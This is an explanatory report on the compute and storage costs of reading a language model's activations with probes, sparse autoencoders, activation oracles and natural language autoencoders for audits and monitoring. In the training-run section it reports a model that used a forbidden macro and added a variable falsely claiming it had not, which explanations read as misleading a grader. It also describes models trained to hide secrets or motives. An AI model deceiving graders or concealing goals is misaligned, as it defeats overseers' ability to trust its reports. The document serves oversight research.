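# The cost of decoding a language model's activations, and what selective monitoring misses

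## Activations and the methods that read them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every piece of text. Activations can carry information that doesn't appear in the model's answer. For example, they may mark a conversation as a safety test even when the reply doesn't mention testing. Several methods now turn activations into plain English, but they are expensive to run, and one long conversation produces hundreds of thousands of activations. Auditors therefore read only a selection and have to judge what the rest might have contained.

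### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A token's position is its place in the sequence. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) learned in training. The model takes the embeddings of the text's tokens as input and predicts the next token.

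A stack of layers does the work in between. Each layer has an attention module, which carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither module overwrites the vector that it receives. It computes an update and adds it, a rule that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write as a sum:

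vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ − 1 + attention update + MLP update

The residual stream is the running vector for each token. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so the vector after layer 40 is the token's embedding plus 80 updates, two from each of the first 40 layers. "Activation" can refer to many quantities inside a network, but in this report it means the residual-stream vector for one token as it leaves one layer.

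A forward pass is one trip through all the layers, from embeddings to prediction. To write a reply, the model runs a forward pass, adds the predicted token to the text and repeats. Attention draws on earlier positions but not later ones, so an activation from the middle of a conversation reflects only the conversation up to that point.

The activations of a finished transcript (the model's input and output) form a grid, with positions running from left to right, layers from bottom to top, and one activation in each cell. A column contains one token's activations at every layer, and a row contains every token's activations at one layer. A method's coverage is the share of cells it has read.

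### The running example: a grid of 800,000 activations

The cost of decoding activations depends on the model and the transcript. The model here is Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta released for anyone to download. It has about 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 80 layers, a width of 8,192 (the count of numbers in each activation) and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens for the family's 70-billion-parameter model. A copy of the configuration file for the chat version of Llama-3.3-70B on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists the same number of layers and the same width, with a vocabulary of exactly 128,256 tokens.

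A transcript of 10,000 tokens gives a grid of 10,000 × 80 = 800,000 cells. This count excludes the embeddings and the intermediate vector inside each layer, after the attention update and before the MLP update.

Ten thousand tokens is a modest length for a transcript. The configuration file allows up to 131,072 positions, and a transcript that filled them would hold about 10.5 million activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to explain every token with their method when a transcript exceeds roughly ten thousand tokens. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and note that such transcripts are common in its audits.

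### Probes, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders

A person would learn very little from reading the 8,192 numbers in an activation, because a single entry rarely represents a single concept. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model encodes more concepts than its vectors have entries by giving each concept a direction that runs across many entries. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. Much of the field still works on the assumption that many concepts correspond to directions, and that the strength of a concept is how far an activation extends along its direction.

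The simplest tool built on this assumption is the linear probe, which takes one activation and returns one score. It multiplies each entry by a learned weight, sums the results and adds a constant. A further function can turn the sum into a probability. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, such as activations from true statements and activations from false ones, so each probe covers one property chosen in advance. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activation contains information that predicts the property, but not that later layers use that information. The probe may also be detecting something that merely tends to accompany the property.

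The logit lens, proposed in 2020 by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, requires no training. A model normally ends a forward pass by multiplying its last activation by its unembedding matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. For Llama-3.3-70B, this turns 8,192 numbers into 128,256 scores, and the highest-scoring tokens suggest what the model would predict if the computation stopped at that layer. However, the matrix fits the format of the last layer. Earlier layers may organise their information differently, and readings from early layers tend to be diffuse. A variant, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer, but it still outputs a ranking of single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to spell is hard to recognise.

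A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses its own dictionary of features instead of the vocabulary. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each active feature's direction by its strength and adding the results. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the feature strengths. According to Barez and colleagues, dictionaries for middle layers are usually four to eight times the width of the activation, or 32,768 to 65,536 features for Llama-3.3-70B. Designs that fix the number of active features commonly set it between 32 and 150.

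Features start out unlabeled, so an analyst or a second language model has to look at the passages that activate each feature most strongly and work out what they have in common. After that, the output for any activation is a short list of labels with strengths. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes a public set for the example model, so an auditor could start there without training anything. However, a concept without a feature cannot appear in the output, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe such gaps as unpredictable.

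### Activation oracles

A verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation as part of its input and produces text about it. One of the two main kinds, the activation oracle, answers questions about a single activation or a sequence of them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) write a prompt that contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each activation and a question in ordinary English, such as whether a review is positive. As the oracle processes this prompt, their code rescales each activation to the length of the oracle's own residual stream vector at the matching placeholder in layer 1, then adds it to that vector.

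An oracle learns from worked examples, so its trainers need activations they already know something about. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three types: questions about the hidden instructions given to a chatbot, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to guess the tokens just before or after the activations. They took the activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model.

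They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One was a version of Llama-3.3-70B that followed encoded instructions in its prompt without revealing them. The oracle recovered the secret with 59% accuracy, against 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a smaller model that hid a single word, the oracle's accuracy was 21%, against 4% for the best earlier method.

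Asking a question is convenient when an auditor knows what to look for, but the question also gives the oracle a cue from which it can produce a plausible answer, regardless of what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question moved the scores by about ten points in either direction.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

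The natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues works without a question. It consists of two models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the target model, the one under study.

1. The target model processes a text, and the researchers take its activation at one chosen layer for one token. They rescale it to length 1, which keeps its direction and discards its magnitude.
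2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector in four or five short snippets. One special token in the prompt marks the place of the vector. The researchers' code swaps the embedding of that token for the activation, multiplied by a constant.
3. The verbalizer writes its description, token by token, as any language model would. This text is the explanation.
4. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the chosen one, processes the explanation inside another fixed prompt. A learned linear map with an added constant turns its activation at the last token into a guess at the original vector.

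The reconstructor has no access to the original text or activation. The score for the round trip is the squared error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², where *h* is the activation and *ĥ* is the reconstructor's guess. This is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The reconstructor uses its general knowledge of activations to fill in whatever the explanation omits, so the error falls when the explanation contains more information about this particular activation.

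The researchers train both the reconstructor and the verbalizer to reduce that error. They train the reconstructor by ordinary regression, with explanations as inputs and true activations as targets. The verbalizer affects the error only through the words it samples, so they can't train it by the same direct calculation and use reinforcement learning instead. For their open models, they sample several explanations of one activation, give higher rewards to those that lead to smaller errors, and adjust the verbalizer to make the better explanations more likely.

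Training cannot start from unmodified copies of the target model, because a language model is not trained to take a mid-layer activation in place of an embedding, and an untrained verbalizer outputs nonsense. The team therefore uses a warm start. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise many text snippets by imagining what a language model would be processing at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. The finished explanations keep the style of the summaries. The team acknowledges that this step introduces biases of unknown size, which they did not study carefully.

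Without the warm start, some early runs drifted into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. The squared error does not require an explanation to be readable or true, and NLA explanations do contain false statements.

### The fraction of variance explained

A squared error means little on its own, so the usual measure of an NLA compares it with the error of a trivial guess. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is

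FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always returned the mean activation would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If the average squared distance from the activations to their mean is 0.5, and the average squared distance from the activations to their reconstructions is 0.1, the FVE is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8.

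Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 for the NLAs they evaluate. At 0.8, a fifth of the variance in the activations is still lost when they are reconstructed from text.

The example model, Llama-3.3-70B, has a public NLA. kitft's *NLA Models*, a collection on Hugging Face, includes a pair for layer 53, about two thirds of the way up the model. The verbalizer has 71 billion parameters and the shortened reconstructor has 47 billion. *kitft/Llama-3.3-70B-NLA-L53-av* (2026), a page from Featherless AI, which hosts the model, gives the pair's FVE as 0.80. The model card for a much smaller pair, kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, gives 0.752. Both figures are for the kind of text the NLAs were trained on, and they may well be lower on unfamiliar text.

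FVE is also a poor way to rank NLAs for different models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than those for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of the five tests of how informative the explanations were. The authors caution that differences between the target models make this comparison hard to interpret.

The pair for Llama-3.3-70B reads only layer 53. An auditor who used it to explain all 10,000 tokens of the example transcript would cover one row of the grid, or 1.25% of it.

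### Audits, training runs and live traffic

How much decoding is practical depends on its purpose. In an audit, investigators choose the transcripts, often because the model did something odd in them, and can spend hours on each one and return to decode more. While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic's staff noticed that early versions sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In the five transcripts they examined, NLA explanations mentioned that language well before the model used it. This pointed the investigators towards faulty training data, and they later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language.

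There is encouraging but limited evidence that such readings help an audit. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an exercise in which an AI agent had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. With an NLA and no access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with fewer than 3% without an NLA, even when it had other interpretability tools. However, Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others in which tools for reading activations gave agents no advantage over the transcript alone in predicting how a model would behave under changed circumstances. That task differs considerably from finding a hidden motive, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

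During reinforcement learning, a model produces transcripts continuously, and a monitor that reads all of them adds computation for every token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it infeasible to apply NLAs to every token of a production run and suggest that SAEs or linear probes might scale. The results aren't needed immediately, so a monitor can process stored transcripts afterwards. In one such case, found in an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro although the task forbade them, and added a variable stating that it had not. The NLA explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning. Training also keeps changing the model, which could make a reading method less reliable over time. NLAs appear to carry over well from one version of a model to the next, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say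 they did not study this carefully.

Live traffic is the hardest setting for decoding activations, because a warning must arrive before the reply goes out to stop it, and the volume is much larger. A service with a million transcripts a day of the example's length would generate 800 billion activations daily. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on conversations with real users, but these were stored samples used for comparison with test transcripts. For monitoring in deployment, Barez and colleagues suggest SAEs with small dictionaries, because they take little compute to run, and consider linear probes more direct when the behaviour of interest is already known. That condition limits the use of probes in live monitoring, since a probe can flag only the property its builders labelled.

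## The cost of capturing activations

A model has to compute every activation in the grid to write its reply, so capturing them adds almost no arithmetic. However, activations exist only briefly. Models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with a limited amount of fast memory. Once a layer has added its updates to the residual stream, the inference software (the program that runs the model for its users) reuses the memory that held the earlier vector. A probe can read an activation before then with little overhead. Reading it later requires a saved copy, which takes up memory, bandwidth and disk space.

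### The size of the grid in bytes

The size of those copies follows from the model's dimensions. At two bytes per number, a common format for running large models, Llama-3.3-70B produces:

- 8,192 × 2 bytes = 16 KB for one activation
- 16 KB × 80 layers = 1.3 MB for one token
- 1.3 MB × 10,000 tokens = 13 GB for the example transcript

The transcript itself takes about 40 KB if each token's number in the vocabulary takes four bytes. The activations are over 300,000 times larger.

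They are also large next to the key-value cache, which is often the biggest item in GPU memory after the model's weights. In every layer, the attention module turns the vector at each position into keys and values. For a later position, it uses the keys to work out how much of each earlier value to add. Keys and values don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them instead of computing them again for each new token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists eight key-value heads for the 70-billion-parameter model. Each token therefore has eight keys and eight values in every layer, and each of these contains 128 numbers:

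(8 + 8) × 128 numbers × 80 layers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

The key-value cache for the transcript takes 3.3 GB, a quarter of what the activations need. Keeping the activations on the GPU would use space that could hold the caches of four conversations of that length, so the server could handle fewer conversations at once. The cache can't replace the activations, because it holds only 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, too few to recover the 8,192 in the activation.

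A million transcripts of this length would produce 13.1 petabytes (PB) of activations. A service that handled a million a day would have to save 152 GB every second. Saving only one layer would reduce this to 164 MB per transcript, or 164 terabytes (TB) per million, and 1.9 GB per second.

### Reading in place during generation

Running the reading method on the GPU, next to the model, and keeping only its result adds the least overhead. In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) built such a system into vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program. They tested nine tools that read or alter a model's internal state, one at a time, on models with up to 123 billion parameters. Throughput fell by 1.84% on average, and a probe on a single layer was among the tools with the least overhead. A probe's score is a few bytes, so little data has to leave the GPU.

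Larger reading methods take more time and memory. In the same tests, an SAE on one layer increased the average time between tokens by 2.6 to 9.1%, and SAEs on five layers increased it by 13.5 to 42.8%. The SAEs also took memory from the key-value cache. On Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same dimensions as the example model, five SAEs occupied 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs. The server handled about 35 conversations at a time with the SAEs active and about 50 after Blum and colleagues switched them off and released their memory.

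Reading activations in place still takes far less computation than running a second model. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared a probe that reused the activations of the model writing the reply with a separate 4-billion-parameter safety model that read the text. They estimated that the safety model needed about 760,000 times as many operations as the probe added. They say this advantage applies only to probes attached to the model that writes the reply, because getting activations from a separate model takes another forward pass.

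The drawback is that only the probe score is stored, and that score won't help investigators who later have a different question about the same transcript.

### Exporting activations while the model runs

To keep the activations themselves, the software has to move them from the GPU to main memory, usually over a PCIe connection, and then perhaps to disk. Even a small model produces a lot of data. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and it processed about 7,400 tokens per second in one of Blum and colleagues' tests with all tools switched off. Exporting every layer at that speed would work out to 1.9 GB per second, or 168 TB per day.

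Capturing activations often slows inference more by disrupting how the GPU runs than by transferring data. Inference software saves time by recording a fixed sequence of GPU operations, called a CUDA graph, and replaying it without step-by-step instructions from the central processor. Many tools for reading activations insert ordinary Python code between these operations, which breaks the recording. Some also make the GPU wait for each copy to finish.

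*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, a system that avoids both problems. It copies each vector into a reserved buffer on the GPU, and a separate process empties the buffer while the model keeps running. When the researchers removed this mechanism in a test on a small model, the overhead of generating one token rose from 5% to 64%. Disruption to the computation caused nearly 95% of that higher overhead, and the transfer caused the rest.

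Another test compared DMI-Lib with older tools on three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. The older tools included NNsight, a research library for inspecting models, and PyTorch hooks, the standard way to attach extra code to a model written in PyTorch. Each tool had to copy internal vectors to main memory while the model answered 500 requests.

| Vectors copied | Software | Measured overhead |
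|---|---|---|
| One per layer, plus two at the end of the model | DMI-Lib | 1.0–3.3% |
| | Hugging Face software with a rewritten generation loop | 20.0–42.5% |
| | NNsight | 21.4–57.2% |
| Seven per layer | DMI-Lib | 0.4–6.8% |
| | PyTorch hooks | 34.0–59.8% |
| | NNsight | 54.1–71.2% |

The developers made these measurements themselves, on models no more than a fifth the size of Llama-3.3-70B. The measurements exclude the overhead of writing to disk, because the developers kept the database of captured vectors in memory. In a separate test, a database on disk added 4.9% to the total running time.

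The differences were larger in live serving, where requests arrive one after another and users wait for replies. Yu and colleagues exported every layer's activations. DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time per token at up to 16 requests per second. The debugging interface of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's inference software, roughly doubled that time at low request rates. The first version of vLLM Hook, a plug-in for vLLM, multiplied it by five to eight, and users waited 10 to 15 times as long for the first token.

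That result may no longer apply to vLLM Hook. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a new version that preserves CUDA graphs by default. They say its overhead during generation is small but give no figure, and they still advise users to capture as few internal states as possible.

Software can't export activations faster than the connection allows. The connection is most likely to limit the export while a model processes a prompt, because the model handles many positions at once and so produces activations much faster than when it writes a reply. In a test with prompts only, DMI-Lib's overhead was 13–32% with a small set of capture points. With all 325 points, including the very large tables of attention weights, it rose to 575–726%. A larger buffer only delayed the slowdown.

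An operator in this position has to accept either slower replies or missing data. By default, DMI-Lib keeps everything and lets the model slow down. In another mode, it discards the data for some requests, which reduced the overhead in one overloaded test from 692% to 56%. The gaps in this mode will fall mostly at the busiest times, and operators cannot calculate their coverage unless they record which requests they dropped.

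### Saving activations to disk

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports storing about 3 TB of data, most of it activations and measurements derived from them. Saving activations slowed generation substantially, and collecting all the data took several weeks to months. 3 TB would hold the activations for about 230 transcripts the size of the running example.

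Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can require petabytes of stored activations. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, used activations from 8 billion tokens. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the activations from one capture point in one layer filled about 110 TB, and the whole project needed about 19 PB. Each activation vector in this model has 3,584 entries, so 110 TB works out to about four bytes per entry. A two-byte format would have halved the storage, so any storage estimate depends on the number format.

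The successor project, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), was larger still. It involved storing about 110 PB of data, though the announcement does not break down that total. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for three places in every layer of five models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. 110 PB would hold the full grids of about 8.4 million example transcripts, or just over eight days of traffic at a million transcripts a day.

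*Llama Scope* (2024) generated activations as SAE training needed them instead of saving them. It calculated that the activations from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B take up 4,096 times as much space as the text, and reading that much data from disk would have slowed training. *Gemma Scope* favored saving them, because it calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs no more than a tenth as much as generating them again.

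That calculation does not carry over directly to monitoring, because SAE training uses all the stored data, often several times, whereas an investigator returns to only a few transcripts. If storing a transcript's activations costs a tenth as much as regenerating them, saving everything is worthwhile only when investigators return to more than one transcript in ten. Prices have probably changed since 2024, but for most live traffic it seems cheaper to keep the text and regenerate activations when someone needs them.

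### Replaying a transcript later

*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) used regeneration. The researchers generated text with vLLM and stored it, then ran the prompt and reply through the same model again. During this second run, they captured the residual stream after each layer and kept the activations at the positions they wanted to study. Attention never draws on later positions, so the second run recovers the original states, apart from small rounding differences that can arise when software groups operations differently.

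For the example transcript, a replay takes 2 × 70 billion × 10,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. The replay requires about as much arithmetic as the original run but finishes sooner, because the model can process all positions together instead of generating one token at a time.

Replaying a transcript exactly requires the same sequence of tokens, including any hidden instructions, and the same version of the model. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of Llama-3.3-70B's weights takes about 140 GB, as much as the activations of 11 transcripts. For a deployed model that rarely changes, keeping a copy of each version takes little storage. During training, the weights change at every update, so investigators can replay a transcript exactly only if someone saved the version that produced it.

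Replaying a transcript through a different model doesn't recover the activations of the model that wrote it, because the replay shows only how the second model represents the text. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, point out that models differ in depth and width, and that even vectors of equal width can use different coordinates.

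Such a replay can still help judge the text. Guan and colleagues passed the finished replies of smaller models through Qwen2.5-32B and used a probe on its activations to decide which replies to block. This works when the harm is visible in the text, but it is poorly suited to auditing for something the original model left out of its reply.

### What to keep for a later investigation

Saving the text and the model version should take priority, because investigators can use the two together to recompute any part of the grid. Saved activations are most valuable when the exact model version won't be available later, or when investigators need to read many transcripts without waiting for replays. The options for what to save differ greatly in size, and each limits what an investigator can read directly from disk.

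| Kept for each transcript | One transcript | One million transcripts | Readable without a replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | 40 KB | 40 GB | No activations |
| Four vectors per layer | 5.2 MB | 5.2 TB | Every layer at a few points |
| One full layer | 164 MB | 164 TB | Every token at that layer |
| All layers | 13.1 GB | 13.1 PB | The whole grid |

*STONIC* (2026), a procedure for measuring the values that models express, uses a version of the four-vector option. It forbids replay, so the software must capture activations during generation. For each layer, the software saves the activations at the last token of the prompt and at the first and last tokens of the reply, plus an average over the whole reply. It updates the average as the model writes, so memory use does not grow with the length of the reply. This suits a study whose questions are fixed in advance. An investigator who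 later suspected one sentence in the middle of a long reply would have only the average, from which that sentence's activations can't be recovered.

Keeping one full layer avoids that problem, but the choice of layer determines which tools will work. For the example model, layer 53 is the natural candidate because the public NLA reads it. A probe trained on layer 30 would not work on the saved layer 53 activations.

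Bakker and Louizos offer a much smaller record. They join the activations from all layers at one position and calculate the angle between the result and the corresponding vectors for 300 to 600 reference examples. At two bytes each, the angles take up about 1 KB. Their probes worked about as well on the angles as on ordinary activations, but a verbalizer needs the original vector, so an auditor who kept only the angles could not generate an explanation later.

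Operators can also save more activations for some transcripts than for others. If a monitor flags one transcript in a thousand, saving the full grid for only those takes 13 TB per million transcripts, less than a tenth of the storage needed to save one layer for all of them. A flag often comes after the earlier activations have been discarded, so the system would have to replay the transcript when it is flagged, while the model version that generated it is still available.

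## The cost of explaining activations

After getting the activations from a live export or a replay, an auditor still has to turn them into something readable. How much computation this takes depends on the method. For Llama-3.3-70B, writing an explanation of one activation takes over a billion times as much arithmetic as calculating a probe score.

### Counting operations

Almost all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of weights. Each weight is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass through a model with *N* parameters takes about 2*N* floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token. For Llama-3.3-70B, this is about 140 billion FLOPs. A reading method that needs another 140 billion FLOPs per token uses as much computation as one forward pass, which doubles the total for the transcript.

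The 2*N* rule leaves out the part of attention that compares each position with all earlier ones, because that part grows with the length of the text. It adds about 9% on average in the example transcript, so the ratios below slightly overstate the relative compute the reading methods need.

The same counting works for those methods. It uses *N* and three other quantities: *d*, the width of an activation (8,192); *V*, the number of tokens in the vocabulary (128,256); and *m*, the number of features in a sparse autoencoder (65,536 here, the upper end of the usual range).

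- A linear probe has *d* weights, so it takes 2*d* FLOPs.
- The logit lens uses the unembedding matrix, which has *d* × *V* weights, so it takes 2*dV* FLOPs.
- The encoder of an SAE is a matrix of *d* × *m* weights and takes 2*dm* FLOPs.
- A verbalizer runs a forward pass for every token it processes. If it is as large as the target model, it takes about 2*N* FLOPs times the number of tokens.

For the example model, these formulas give the following costs. They are arithmetic, not measurements.

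| Method | FLOPs per activation | One layer, in passes per token | All 80 layers, in passes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 16,384 | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 |
| SAE encoder, 65,536 features | 1.1 billion | 0.008 | 0.6 |
| Logit lens | 2.1 billion | 0.015 | 1.2 |
| Verbalizer, 130-token explanation | 18 trillion | 130 | 10,400 |
| Verbalizer, 500-token explanation | 70 trillion | 500 | 40,000 |

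The verbalizer rows include only the tokens of the explanation. The last column also requires a verbalizer for each layer, but the public one for this model reads only layer 53.

### Probes, SAEs and the logit lens

Running a probe on every layer takes about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of a forward pass. Running a thousand different probes on every layer would add about 1%. The main expense is collecting labelled examples to train the probes.

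The logit lens multiplies an activation by the unembedding matrix, which has about 1.05 billion weights. The model normally uses this matrix once per token. Applying the lens at all 80 layers takes 84 billion multiplications per token, more than the number of weights in the whole model. An auditor who only wants to follow the scores of a few words can multiply the activation by the weights for those words alone. Each word then takes as much compute as a probe, but the auditor can't see how it ranks against the rest of the vocabulary.

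An SAE needs only its encoder to list the active features, so the table omits the decoder. Using 32,768 features instead of 65,536 reduces the compute for all layers to 0.3 passes. Labelling the features is a separate, one-off expense. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that its pipeline could label 1.5 million features of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. At the same price per feature, labelling 65,536 features in each of 80 layers would cost about $4,500 to $30,000. This estimate is rough because it relies on old prices for an old model.

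### Verbalizers

Verbalizers are in a different cost range because they write text, and their cost depends mainly on how long the explanations are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the output of natural language autoencoders (NLAs) at about 500 tokens per activation. The open verbalizers they released write much less, with an average of 130 tokens and a maximum of 150 (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026, *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*).

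Processing the example transcript takes 10,000 forward passes, one for each token. The same amount of computation can generate 77 explanations of 130 tokens, or 20 explanations of 500 tokens. The grid has 800,000 activations, so an auditor who doubles the computation spent on the transcript can explain less than 0.01% of them.

The same formula applies to activation oracles, but their answers can be much shorter. An oracle the same size as the target model that processed a 30-token prompt and gave a five-token answer would need about 35 passes per activation. Each further question about that activation would need about 35 more.

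Checking an explanation takes additional compute. The reconstructor in kitft's pair for Llama-3.3-70B has 47 billion parameters, so running it on a 130-token explanation takes about as much compute as 87 single-token passes through the 70B model. An auditor can skip this step, but then has no reconstruction score for that explanation. Repeated sampling also multiplies the compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample explanations with some randomness, so the same activation can produce different text each time. In one experiment, they averaged the results from five explanations of a single activation.

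Someone also has to read the explanations. Explaining every token of the example transcript at one layer, with 130 tokens per explanation, produces 1.3 million tokens, or about a million words, which would take a person 65 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Researchers therefore usually give the explanations to another language model. Torrielli and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash answer one yes-or-no question about each explanation, such as whether it concerned the threat under audit. Such a judge has to read the question and every explanation, but it writes very little and can be a smaller model than the target.

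Torrielli and colleagues explained every position, which shows that this is possible when transcripts are short. The median transcript length in their four datasets ranged from 74 to 264 positions. The largest of their four models, Llama-3.3-70B, might need up to four B200s, a newer NVIDIA GPU than the H100. Across the four models they generated 4.7 million explanations, which would cover fewer than six full grids for a 10,000-token transcript.

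### Why time and price differ from operation counts

FLOPs measure how much arithmetic a method needs, but the time and money the method takes also depend on how efficiently the hardware does that arithmetic. A small addition can therefore slow a model by more than its share of the FLOPs. One SAE adds less than 1% to the example model's FLOPs, but the single-layer SAEs that Blum and colleagues tested on other models slowed generation by up to about 9%.

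The main complication with verbalizers is that they write one token at a time, so a 130-token explanation takes 130 sequential steps.

Each of those steps also uses the GPU poorly if the verbalizer is writing only one explanation. The GPU has to read every weight from its memory, at two bytes per weight, and does only two operations with each, or one per byte. A modern GPU could do hundreds of operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so most of its computing capacity sits idle.

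Batching solves this problem when there are many activations to explain. The GPU reads each weight once and uses it for all the explanations in the batch. NLA explanations suit batching because they are independent and similar in length. Memory limits the batch size, since each explanation needs its own key-value cache. For a verbalizer with the dimensions of Llama-3.3-70B, the cache for a 130-token explanation takes about 43 MB, so 200 explanations take 8.5 GB, or 33 GB at 500 tokens each.

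Explaining activations is better suited to audits than to live monitoring. An auditor with a stored transcript can explain thousands of positions in parallel, and the time each one takes matters little. A live monitor that needs an explanation before releasing a reply must wait for the verbalizer to write all 130 tokens. If the verbalizer writes at the same speed as the target model, the user's extra wait is the time the target would take to write another 130 tokens, plus the time needed to judge the explanation.

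Prompt caching further reduces the computation. The prompt that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give their verbalizer contains about 75 words, or roughly 100 tokens. Processing all of it for every activation would raise the total for a 130-token explanation from 130 passes to about 230. However, the activation comes near the end of the prompt and the text before it is always the same, so the inference software can calculate the keys and values for that text once and reuse them. Only the activation and the few tokens after it need new computation, which adds perhaps 15 passes per explanation. An oracle benefits less if its question comes after the activation, because the software then has to process the question again each time.

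The number format of a model's weights affects the price of running it, even when the number of operations stays the same. Neuronpedia's *nla-gemma3-27b-av-FP8* is a copy of the public verbalizer for Google's Gemma-3-27B that stores most weights in one byte instead of two. This roughly halves the memory the weights need and the data the GPU reads at each step. Lower precision can also alter what a model writes, so an auditor should compare a sample of explanations from both versions before relying on the one-byte version.

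The table gives a rough estimate of the GPU-hours needed for the example transcript. NVIDIA rates an H100 at just under 1,000 trillion operations per second for two-byte numbers. The estimate is based on the verbalizer running at a tenth of that speed, which is plausible with large batches but far too optimistic if it generates one explanation at a time.

| Positions explained | Explanations | H100-hours at 130 tokens each | H100-hours at 500 tokens each |
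|---|---|---|---|
| Every token at one layer | 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Every token at all 80 layers | 800,000 | 40 | 156 |

Kameshr's model card for *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* gives a price of about $25 for 9.5 hours on one H100, or $2.60 an hour. At that rate, explaining one layer of the transcript would cost $1 to $5, and the whole grid about $100 to $400.

These sums are affordable for a single transcript that an investigator has good reason to suspect, but they become unaffordable at high volume. For a service with a million such transcripts a day, explaining every token at one layer would require about 21,000 H100s running around the clock at 130 tokens per explanation, or about 81,000 at 500 tokens. Generating the transcripts themselves would require about 160 H100s at the same assumed speed.

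### Anthropic's limits on long transcripts and training runs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a limit of roughly ten thousand tokens for explaining a whole transcript, which applies to NLAs that read a single layer. At 500 tokens per explanation, a transcript of that length requires about five million tokens of output.

The limit is one team's rule of thumb rather than a technical boundary. It depends on the size of the target model, which Anthropic does not publish for Claude, and on how well the verbalizer runs on the available hardware. The estimate for Llama-3.3-70B suggests that a well-equipped team could go past ten thousand tokens for a few important transcripts. Doing so for the thousands of long transcripts an audit can produce would be much harder.

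In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) still describe NLAs as too expensive to apply to every token of long transcripts. Their statement isn't independent evidence, because they cite Fraser-Taliente and colleagues for it and Mossing worked on both papers, but it suggests the problem remained unsolved after the first release. Anthropic has said it is working on making NLAs cheaper.

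Simple arithmetic also supports the view of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that explaining every token of a production reinforcement-learning run is infeasible. Generating a token takes one forward pass. Learning from it takes the equivalent of roughly three more: one to process the token again and about two to calculate how to change the weights. If training takes about four passes per token, writing a 500-token explanation of every token at one layer would add about 125 times the computation of the run. Explanations of 130 tokens would still add more than 30 times.

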